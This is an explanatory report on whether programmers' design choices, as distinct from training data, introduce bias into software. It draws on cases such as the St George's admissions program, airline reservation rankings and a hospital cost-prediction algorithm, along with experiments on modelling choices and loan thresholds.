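# Programmers' cognitive biases as a source of algorithmic bias

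## What does it mean for a programmer to bias a system?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency of a computer system's outputs to favour or disfavour some people, or to err in one direction, without good reason. A lending program is biased, for example, if it turns down women more often than men whose finances are the same. The definition includes "without good reason" because a lender has to treat some applicants differently from others to stay in business. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses a similar definition, in which some people gain or lose more than others "without a justified reason". Researchers disagree about what needs justifying, so two people can agree on what a system's outputs are and still disagree about whether it is biased. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, reserve "bias" for systematic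 error, so they don't apply the word to a real and accurately measured difference between populations, even if that difference is unfair.

People usually explain algorithmic bias in one of two ways, which *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) labels "biased training data" and "biased programmers". According to the first explanation, a system learns from records of an unfair world and reproduces that unfairness. According to the second, the people who write software are an unrepresentative group with conscious or unconscious biases, some of which end up in the code.

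Some practitioners find the programmer account obvious. In the interviews for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), people who build AI systems named their own confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (staying too close to the first figure or idea one meets) as causes of biased systems. One of them said, "We cannot talk about bias in AI without talking about bias in ourselves." Their testimony may well be right, but the programmer account is a claim about how a program would have differed if somebody else had written it, and nobody can see that by introspection.

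### From data to decision

Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the running example of a bank that wants software to approve loans. If the bank uses a learned model, the team building it starts with records of past customers. Each record has some features (income, debts, occupation) and a label, such as whether the person repaid the loan. The team chooses the prediction target, which is what the model has to guess. It also prepares the records, for example by filling in missing credit histories or merging detailed medical specialities into "physician". With 1,000 records, the team might train candidate models on 600, compare them on 100 and keep 300 for a final test.

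Training is a search. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write it as

f* = argmin L(f) over all f in Ω, with L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

xᵢ stands for the features of person i, yᵢ for that person's label, and L for the total penalty for wrong guesses. Ω is the family of functions the computer may search, such as all straight-line relationships. The computer returns the function in Ω with the smallest penalty. Without some limit on Ω, infinitely many functions fit the records perfectly, and most of them memorise the records and fail on new people. Someone therefore has to choose Ω, and also L. Specialists call the preference for some functions over others "inductive bias", a technical term that does not imply unfairness.

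The finished model typically gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The bank needs a yes or a no, so someone sets a threshold. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that a decision that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another. Hellström and colleagues describe one way this can go wrong. When the training data include few members of a small group, the model's predictions about them are less certain, so fewer of them pass a threshold that requires high certainty.

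A rule-based program has no training step. A person writes its rules directly, such as one that refuses a loan to anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, so that person's beliefs about safe borrowers become part of the program. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* treats the designer's assumptions as a possible source of bias in such systems and training data as a further source in machine learning. Friedman and Nissenbaum categorized the types of bias in software in 1996, well before learned models became common.

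### What the programmer has to decide

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, such as "rank applicants by how likely they are to repay within five years". It is underspecified wherever it leaves a decision to the programmer. These decisions are design choices, for example whether to count a missing credit history as average or bad.

*Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for working data scientists, reports that they spend a minority of their time training the algorithm and most of it on "somewhat subjective decisions" about what to predict, how to sample and clean the data, and how to turn scores into a policy. Suppose an employer asks for a model that identifies good employees. "Good" could mean punctual, well reviewed or long-serving. If the data scientist chooses long service, and the workplace happens to be more pleasant for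 men than for women, the target will track gender without tracking ability. A different measure of "good" might shrink the gap between men and women, even with the same request from the employer and the same personnel files.

A programmer choosing between options sometimes has a reason for the choice and sometimes relies on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that often works, such as judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Heuristics can produce cognitive biases, which are systematic and repeated departures of judgement from what the evidence or the task supports. *Studying human-to-computer bias transference* (Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen, 2021) distinguishes a bias from an error. A programmer who once mistypes an age limit has made an error, while one who regularly underestimates how many people have no credit card, because everyone they know has one, has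 a cognitive bias.

Johansen and colleagues expect people to rely on mental shortcuts when they have too much information, too little time or too little to go on, and they single out underspecified software requirements as an example of having too little to go on. They suggest that the programmer fills a gap in the specification with whatever comes to mind, and the program then repeats that choice for every applicant. This explanation would sound plausible whether or not it were true, so it needs a definition that an experiment could contradict.

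### Swapping the programmer

Write the bias of a system as

B(M(D, S, P, C))

D is the data, S the specification, P the traits of the programmer and C the context in which the programmer works. From these comes a program, M. B is a measure of how far M's outputs lean, and in which direction. Bias transfer occurs when D and S stay the same, somebody swaps P or C for another value that is irrelevant to the task, and B changes on average:

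E[B(M(d, s, p, c))] ≠ E[B(M(d, s, p′, c))]

or the same with c and c′ in place of p and p′. E is the average over many programmers. Johansen and colleagues, who put forward the hypothesis, have both kinds of swap in mind. Under background they include education and line of work, under context the developer's tools and the software requirements. In the formula the requirements belong to S and stay fixed, so C covers the rest: tools, deadlines, what the programmer happened to read that morning.

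One way to measure B is an audit manipulation, which changes a single attribute of an input and records whether the output changes. d'Alessandro and colleagues give the general form as the expected decision for a person with the protected attribute minus the expected decision for an otherwise identical person without it, averaged over many people. This is easy to test with a program, because one can give it the same application twice with only the gender changed. However, a program that never reads an applicant's race but penalises certain postcodes will pass the audit and may still reject one race far more often than another, so whether one finds bias can depend on the measure chosen for B.

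The definition is narrower than it looks. If trained statisticians build fairer models than beginners because they know more, the difference doesn't count as bias, since competence is relevant to the task. The definition also excludes habits that every programmer shares. If all programmers assume that a person has one fixed surname, swapping one programmer for another changes nothing, even though the assumption may prevent some people from using the system. Nor does the definition specify a mechanism. A change in B after a swap could come from a heuristic, different experience or different effort, and further evidence is needed to tell which.

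The clearest test uses clean data, meaning data that represent the people the system will judge and are measured equally well for every group. For the bank, the data would cover everyone who applied, including people whom earlier loan officers refused, and would record repayments to informal lenders as carefully as repayments to banks. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe how real lending data fail on both points. They call such failures statistical bias and distinguish them from societal bias, which can remain in accurate data because the data may record an unjust arrangement. A system built on clean data can therefore be unfair even if no programmer's quirks contributed. Bias transfer is therefore a difference between two values of B, because a single value above zero does not show whether the programmer contributed to the unfairness.

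Suppose we define a system's gap as the approval rate for men minus the approval rate for women with identical finances. Twenty programmers with a background in banking each build the system, and their programs have an average gap of 6 percentage points. Twenty equally skilled programmers from other trades get the same data and specification, and their programs average 0. Leaving chance aside, that difference is bias transfer. If instead both groups average 0 but individual programs range from −5 to +5, the programmers have made different choices where the task left room for them, and the programs favour neither men nor women overall. Statisticians would call this spread variance and use "bias" only for an average that differs from zero. The spread still matters to a woman who applies to the one bank that runs the +5 program, but it calls for a different remedy, such as averaging several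 programs.

A programmer can also discriminate deliberately, for example by writing a program that keeps women out. B registers this just as it registers an oversight, because B depends on outputs, not motive. The interesting hypothesis, though, concerns influence that the programmer does not notice. Stinson (2022), in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, recommends separating the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it, which seems right. Coders' good intentions are no evidence that the model is fair, and the absence of intent to discriminate does not settle whether they are to blame. Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, where people knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligence, where they are unaware of a risk they ought to have seen.

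### Can anything except data be biased?

Many computer scientists have doubted that there is much to study in how programmers bias systems. In June 2020, someone gave a blurred picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a tool that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones, and got back a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and he added that if the same system were trained on faces from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that the harms can't be reduced to dataset bias. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, compiled the long argument that followed.

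LeCun's case is better than his critics tended to acknowledge. He argued that older systems relied on hand-designed features, which were a primary cause of bias. Modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which removes most of the places where a designer's preconceptions could get in and leaves data as the main source. D'Alessandro and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. With unlimited data and computing power, training yields a classifier that perfectly mirrors the process that produced the data, so any prejudice in the classifier must already have been in that process. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) give a practical version in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split a model's unfairness into components and argue that where it comes from small samples or unmeasured variables, developers should collect more data and leave the model unconstrained.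 In their case studies, this often reduced discrimination without reducing accuracy.

Part of the opposing case depends on what "algorithm" means. Stinson observes that an algorithm obviously cannot be biased if the word means a piece of mathematics, but can be if it means an entire automated decision system. Stinson uses an intermediate sense, a set of rules for a particular task, and gives alphabetical order as an example. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used surnames to assign pupils to online classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The data contained no errors. The same rule does no harm when it sorts people into queues at a conference desk.

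Learned systems also provide examples, such as k-means, a standard method for dividing points into k clusters. It places k centres so as to minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues in which the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. With k set to two, the method puts both centres inside the large group and in effect treats the small one as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues altered the objective slightly, without changing the data, and each group got its own centre. *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that improving a system's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

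The perfect-mirror argument overlooks the choice of what the model should mirror, which more data will not settle. With enough data, a model trained to predict arrests will mirror arrests, but somebody decided that arrests would stand in for crime. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* makes the general point that a prediction problem has no single "true" solution from which considerations of fairness then depart. Biased data are also not sufficient for a biased model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) works through a case in which managers discriminate against black applicants, so those who are hired have had to meet a higher standard. A model trained on the performance of past hires then favours black applicants more than it would have if the managers had been fair.

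LeCun denied within days that he had meant data was the only cause of bias, and he listed five: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. The claim that only data can be biased thus lost its most prominent defender. People still disagree about how much each cause contributes, and that question may have no general answer. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) offers evidence that unfairness comes from the way a modelling choice interacts with a particular flaw in the data, and that the ranking of algorithms by fairness changes when the flaw changes.

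### Where the data end and the programmer begins

The formula treats D and P as separate inputs, but they are not quite separate, because people's choices shape the data. Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased" because it presents the data as a static artifact, cut off from the series of human choices that produced it. People decide whom to sample and what to record. They also label the examples, and their prejudices can affect the labels. Cleaning the data can also skew it. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how filters meant to remove toxic language from training text also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

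Taxonomies differ in whether they classify these acts under data or under developers. Hellström and colleagues put the designer's choice of features and prediction target under data generation, while *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* puts labelling and the handling of noisy data under bias that comes from developers. Neither is mistaken, but a reader who relied on the labels alone could count the same decision as evidence that bias comes from data or that it comes from developers.

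The most workable place to draw the line between data and design choices is the moment the programmer receives the dataset. From here on, "data" means the dataset as received, including every decision already made by the people who sampled, measured and labelled it. What the programmer does next is a design choice, even if it alters the data. This includes picking the target, deleting odd rows, filling gaps, merging categories and changing labels. An annotator's prejudice is a human bias, but it counts as part of the data. Dropping applicants with foreign addresses because their records look messy is a design choice if the programmer does it. When one person both gathers the data and builds the model, collecting and labelling count as design choices too, and a fair comparison of programmers would then have to give each of them access to the same sources.

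This boundary is a convention. Hellström and colleagues' scheme would classify a badly chosen target as a fault in the data, while this report attributes it to the programmer. Any estimate of the share of bias that comes from programmers therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn.

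## Can software with no training data be biased?

Hand-written programs largely avoid the problem of separating the effects of data from those of design choices. Any bias in their outputs comes from the rules, the instructions behind those rules or the way people use the program. Programmers make many design choices in learned models too, but one always has to ask how much the training data contributed to any bias.

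Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems" is mostly about hand-written software. They examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law, and applied the word "biased" to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. A system must meet both conditions. A random glitch that lowers the credit rating of one applicant who happens to have a Hispanic surname is unfair but not systematic. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer the system ran, and it contributed to 28 deaths. That error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't count it as bias because it did not favour one group of people over another.

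"Bias in Computer Systems" sorts bias by its origin. Preexisting bias existed before the software, in society, in an institution or in an individual such as the client or the designer, and it can enter a program deliberately or without anyone noticing. The paper's example is an automated loan adviser that marks down people from "undesirable" neighbourhoods. Technical bias comes from how somebody solved a technical problem, for example by using the alphabetical order of airlines to decide which plane takes off first. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the world differ from what the designers planned for.

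### Flights and hospital posts

In the 1980s, two reservation systems dominated American travel agencies: Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, and Apollo, which belonged to United. Both preferred journeys on which a single airline flew every leg. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a traveller who flies from Phoenix to New York with American and then on to London. A simplified version of the ranking rule, with the lowest score shown first, would be

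score = hours of travel + w × (number of changes of airline)

Suppose a traveller flies with American Airlines from Phoenix to New York, where American and British Airways both offer a flight that reaches London 14 hours after the traveller left Phoenix. If w is 2, the journey scores 14 with American all the way and 16 with British Airways for the second flight. The traveller has to change planes in New York either way, so the penalty doesn't correspond to any extra trouble. The term containing w doesn't refer to any particular airline, but it favours companies that fly both inside the United States and abroad over foreign airlines with few American domestic routes and American airlines with no international ones. The display made this worse, because each screen held only two to five options and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

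The same rule can involve either preexisting or emergent bias. If American wanted to sell its own seats, the bias is preexisting. But Friedman and Nissenbaum also imagine a system built only for domestic airlines, where the rule treats nobody unfairly until international airlines join. The bias is then emergent. In Sabre's case, American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in the 1980s that preferential display of the airline's flights was the competitive reason for creating the system. That commercial motive was explicit, so there is no need to assume that the programmers had a blind spot.

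Friedman and Nissenbaum's medical example is the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital posts. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and an algorithm produces the match. Critics charged that it favoured the hospitals whenever the two sides' wishes conflicted. A case with two students and two hospitals shows how that can happen:

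| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake |
| Ben | Lake | City |
| City Hospital | Ben | Ana |
| Lake Hospital | Ana | Ben |

Suppose the hospitals make the offers, City to Ben and Lake to Ana. Each student has one offer and keeps it, so both hospitals get their first choice and both students get their second. If the students apply to the hospitals instead, Ana goes to City and Ben to Lake, and both students get their first choice. Both matches are stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they have. A programmer whose specification requires only a stable match therefore has to decide which side proposes, and could easily choose without realising that it matters.

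The original algorithm worked essentially like the version in which hospitals make the offers. This made little difference in practice. When the economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson reran several years of real matches in the 1990s with applicants making the offers, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different post. The matching program has let applicants make the offers since 1998.

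Couples had a more serious complaint. The algorithm treated each applicant separately, so a good post for one partner could be a long way from any post for the other. It dated from the 1950s, when few medical students were women and few couples were looking for posts together, and the problem grew as more women entered medicine. Friedman and Nissenbaum classify this as emergent bias. The designers may have failed to imagine such couples, or they may have sensibly built for the applicants they had.

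### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used an admissions program whose bias is unusually well documented. In the 1970s, the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, helped read the forms, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* he wanted to save time and hold every applicant to the same standard. He analysed how the staff made their choices and wrote a program to do the same, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 British Medical Journal editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). He modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

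The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) how he discovered that gender and ethnicity affected applicants' scores. In November 1986 he saw an administrator, William Evans, entering an application on a screen that had questions about both. Collier asked Evans to make the applicant male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked for the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the first candidate would get an interview and the second would not.

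This was an audit manipulation, though it changed two attributes at once and so could not show how much each of them counted. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated racial discrimination in Britain, supplied the missing figures. IEEE Spectrum reports that it found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and of 3 points, on average, for being a woman. In outline, then,

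score = A + 15n + 3f

where A stands for everything else on the form, n is 1 for a non-European name and f is 1 for a woman. The two penalties add up to 18, which is exactly the gap that Collier saw.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the commission the next day. According to *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* (City St George's), they had already published evidence that year of racial and sexual discrimination in selection by London medical schools. The commission's report, *Medical school admissions* (1988), found St George's guilty of both kinds of discrimination. Four days after its publication, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three people it had rejected.

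Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of applicants, but about 12% of interview places, because the school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants. About 70% of interviewees received an offer. If the same proportion of those 60 would have received one, the program deprived them of around 40 offers a year. The accounts differ on who the 60 were. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the figure for non-Caucasian candidates alone, and for a single year.

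A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. By Collier's account, Evans raised the problem in 1984 and his manager told him to keep it confidential. According to Younge, the school nevertheless said it had no idea the program took account of race. Its student body gave little cause for suspicion, since 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to the many non-Caucasian students who came in by another route. About 37% of non-Caucasian students entered through clearing, the late round in which universities fill spare places after exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Looking only at the students would not have revealed what Collier found by changing two answers on a screen.

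St George's is a mixed case because Franglen tuned the program to copy past human selections. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that it introduced no new bias and only reproduced what the school's selectors were already doing. Some later writers retell the story as one about machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the old admission files "training data" and says the program picked up the pattern from them. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), which cites the commission's report, instead says that an employee put negative weightings for women and non-Caucasians into the program so that its decisions would resemble earlier ones. This fits better with Lowry and Macpherson's account, in which a person fitted the program to past decisions. Somebody had to put the penalty for foreign names into the St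 George's program, whereas a learned model can pick one up without anyone deciding to include it.

That still doesn't make it a case of bias transfer, which requires that a different programmer with the same instructions would have written a program with a different bias. If the job was to copy the panel, an unprejudiced programmer might have arrived at the same penalties, because they improved the match with the panel's decisions. But Franglen seems to have set himself the job. He chose agreement with the panel as the test of success, when he could have tried to predict, say, which applicants would become good doctors. He also had some room to leave the penalties out. By the highest estimate, removing them would have brought 60 people into the interviews and pushed 60 others out, changing 120 of 2,000 decisions, so the program would still have agreed with the panel about most applicants.

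### A rule for names

Most biased code is much more ordinary than this. In 2010 the programmer John Graham-Cumming complained that a computer system had rejected his last name because it contained invalid characters. His complaint prompted another programmer, Patrick McKenzie, to write a list of false assumptions about names, whose opening Durusau (2014), in *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, quotes. A rule that would reject Graham-Cumming's name is

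`^[A-Za-z]{2,}$`

This is a regular expression, a pattern that the typed text has to match. The first and last symbols mark the beginning and end of the text, the square brackets allow only unaccented letters from A to Z, and the part in curly brackets requires at least two letters. "Smith" passes, but "Graham-Cumming" fails because of the hyphen, "O'Brien" because of the apostrophe, "García" because of the accent, "de Souza" because of the space, and the Korean surname "O" because it is too short. A person's chance of having their name accepted depends heavily on where their family comes from.

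Sometimes the assumption is in the form itself. The login code in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, divides a user's name into first name and last name. Simon Willison, one of Django's creators, objected to this in *17th June 2010* because it ignores cultural differences. Many Indonesians have only one name and so have nothing to put in the second box. The programmer of a site built on Django may never have thought about this, because somebody else made the choice years earlier.

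A tidied copy of McKenzie's list by a programmer with the username jm3 includes the belief that people whose names break the system are "weird outliers" who should have had acceptable names, like 田中太郎. That name, Tanaka Tarō, is roughly the Japanese equivalent of John Smith, and McKenzie was working in Japan. The example is a joke, but which names look normal does depend on where the programmer lives. It is unclear how often such assumptions end up in software. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a review of naming practices for natural language processing researchers, reports that bad assumptions about names are widespread in that field, but it bases this on experience, not a count.

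A programmer can also have a reason for a strict rule. A contributor to the online discussion *LWers try to figure things out from relatively simple principles* grants that a name might contain a number, but says that most numbers in name fields are probably typing errors. Depending on what the database is for, preventing those errors may matter more than accommodating a few unusual names. This may be a poor trade, especially for the people it excludes, but the programmer who made it had not overlooked them.

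### From the code back to the programmer

These cases are enough to refute the claim that only data can make a system biased. It is much harder to get from them to a cognitive bias. Suppose a reviewer finds the name rule above and considers two explanations. Either the programmer never thought of names like García (H₁), or the programmer thought of them and decided that blocking typing errors mattered more (H₂). By Bayes' rule, once the reviewer has seen the rule R, the odds are

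P(H₁ | R) / P(H₂ | R) = [P(R | H₁) / P(R | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Both explanations predict the rule about equally well, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the reviewer's odds barely change. Someone who already believed that programmers have cultural blind spots will see one here, but copying an old form would produce the same line of code. To tell the explanations apart, the reviewer needs evidence besides the code, such as the written requirements or the programmer's reaction on hearing that García can't register.

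There is more evidence of this kind for St George's than for most cases, and it doesn't point to a hidden bias. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) presents the program as a real-world example of "unconscious bias". Yet when Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal and had to stop, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." IEEE Spectrum reports that he had also assured an internal review that the rules about names and birthplaces came from past admissions and would have only marginal effects. If Franglen said these things, he knew that the rules were there. He may have sincerely underestimated their effect, which could have been a cognitive bias, or he may have been defending his work. The quoted reply also depends on Collier's memory 34 years later, and Collier was a party to the dispute.

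Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of preexisting bias covers both deliberate and unnoticed prejudice, whether the designer's own or the institution's, so it doesn't settle the question. Franglen was both an assessor and the programmer, so even a full confession from him might not have revealed whose prejudice the 15 points represented.

In a chapter of Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's collection *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), John Wrench treats St George's as one of the rare cases in which anyone could prove discrimination by the people who control university entry. He notes that biases in human thought are harder to identify than biases in a computer program. Cases like this also come to light because something went wrong and somebody noticed. There is no matching list of programmers who had the same habits of mind but wrote fair rules, so the known cases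 don't show how often such habits end up in code.

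## With the data fixed, how much do modelling choices matter?

Programmers make many decisions that nobody writes down when they build a learned model, but researchers can easily test the effects of most of them by computer. They keep the dataset fixed, change one decision, retrain the model and check whether the gap between groups has changed. This measures how much a programmer's preference for one option could matter, though it doesn't explain the preference.

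### What to predict

US hospitals use commercial software to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the scores from one widely used program with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

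The program did not use race. It was built to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had medical costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

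To isolate the effect of the target, they trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
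| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and each model was reasonably good at finding patients who did badly on the other two measures. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and last rows of the table. Obermeyer and colleagues also estimate that if the original program had ranked equally ill patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that uses patients' actual illnesses, which no program could know in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a different programmer could have achieved.

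The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to replace the target with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

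This case could be attributed to either the data or the programmer. The records contained diagnoses as well as costs, so predicting cost was a design choice. But that choice hurt Black patients only because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the data already reflected that inequality. If spending had tracked illness equally for everyone, cost would have been a crude but racially neutral target. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean the labels. They therefore count the choice of label as part of the data, though under a stricter definition of data, it would be the programmer's.

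Another programmer would also probably have made the same choice. Cost was well recorded, and saving money was one of the aims of the extra care. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used programs of this kind by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar ones. A habit shared by a whole industry doesn't count as bias transfer, though it can harm many people.

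### Features and missing records

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has data on each applicant's rent payments and any credit card history. For applicants without cards, rent may be the only evidence that they pay on time. If a programmer drops the rent column, the model can still separate good borrowers from bad ones among cardholders, but it can't reliably do so among people without cards, and the reliable borrowers in that group are hurt most.

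Letting software choose the features, as programmers often do, doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) measures how the gap between groups changes when a standard tool keeps only the features most closely related to the target. The largest possible gap is 1. With a simple model on census records about income, the gap changed by up to 0.23 while accuracy changed by no more than 0.02. With the same tool on records about re-arrest, the gap changed by no more than 0.06. Accuracy changed so little in both cases that a programmer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no sign of a change.

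How programmers handle missing values can also affect fairness. If members of one group more often lack a credit history, deleting incomplete records removes that group disproportionately from the training data. Filling the gaps with the average makes its members look like typical borrowers, even if they aren't. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews experiments on both methods. One found that filling gaps gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deleting records. Another concluded that each method's effect depends on the type of model trained afterwards, so programmers can't rely on one method to be fair in every case. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) adds that different ways of removing outliers, or of splitting records into training and test sets, can substantially change reported performance.

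### The model and its training

The type of model can matter even if the programmer never thinks about groups. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) studied face identification, in which a network matches one photograph of a person to another. They trained 29 architectures (ways of arranging a network's layers) on gender-balanced subsets of two widely used photograph collections, in 355 runs with different settings. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person, so a count of zero is a correct match. They measured unfairness as the difference between the average counts for men and women.

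Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and the gender difference was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. Dooley and colleagues then searched by computer for architectures and settings that gave both a low error rate and a small gender difference. On the larger collection, a standard network called Swin had an error rate of 5.5% and a gender difference of 0.38, while a network from the search had 3.7% and 0.23. The search may have worked by finding a network that encodes less about gender. A small classifier could identify a person's gender from that network's final layer 70% of the time, compared with at least 86% for three networks of the standard design on which the search was based.

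Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", which is stronger than their results support. Equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee that the photographs of each are equally clear or varied, so the architectures may differ in how they handle a flaw in the data. The best architectures also differed between the two collections. When the team retrained some of the networks from different random starting points, a few gave very different results each time. Part of the spread between single runs is therefore due to chance rather than programmers' preferences.

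More recently, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested which settings matter in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, using more than 10,000 hours of processor time on seven image datasets. The optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of examples) and the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups. The number of layers and the batch size had weaker or inconsistent effects. Whether the programmer started from a network that somebody else had already trained also mattered. That is a design choice, but it brings in another dataset, so the data are no longer strictly fixed.

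The objective in ordinary training is the total penalty for errors, L(f). A programmer who cares about groups can instead minimise

L(f) + λ × gap(f)

where gap(f) measures the difference between groups and λ sets how much it counts. Tan and colleagues tried a method of this kind on portraits, where the model had to say whether a person's hair was wavy. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. A score for how similar the error rates were for men and women, with 100 as the best, rose from 82 to 94. On photographs of skin lesions the same method also evened out the error rates between younger and older patients, but it made the model noticeably worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The right λ is debatable, then, and a programmer who has never heard of such penalties has in effect set it to zero.

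Some objectives, such as privacy, affect groups by accident. Private training methods limit how much a model can learn from any one person, so that nobody can later extract that person's details. The usual method trims the adjustment each training example would make to the model if it exceeds a limit, then adds random noise. Examples from a small group tend to produce larger adjustments, because the model fits them badly at first, so trimming affects them more. Earlier researchers had suggested that the harm disappears if the programmer tunes the settings specifically for private training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tried up to 384 combinations of settings on each dataset and found that tuning helps but does not reliably remove the harm. The results also depended on the measure used. On census data, private training widened the gap between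 men and women in accuracy but not in another common measure of performance.

### Where to put the cut-off

The threshold is the easiest choice to study on paper, because we can hold both the model and the data fixed. Suppose the bank's model gives every applicant one of three probabilities of repaying the loan, and that these scores are calibrated in both groups, so 80% of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 repay.

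| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the bank approves only the top row, which is 50% of group A and 20% of group B. With a cut-off of 0.4, it approves the top two rows, which is 80% of A and 70% of B. The difference in approval rates falls from 30 percentage points to 10.

Accuracy doesn't favour either cut-off. The bank is right about 80% of the 70 people in the top row, whom it approves, and about 80% of the 50 people in the bottom row, whom it refuses. For the 80 people in the middle it is right half the time whatever it does, since half of them will repay. The expected number of correct decisions is

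0.8 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 136

out of 200, or 68%, at both cut-offs. A specification that asks only for the most accurate decisions leaves the programmer free to approve or refuse 80 people, 50 of them from group B.

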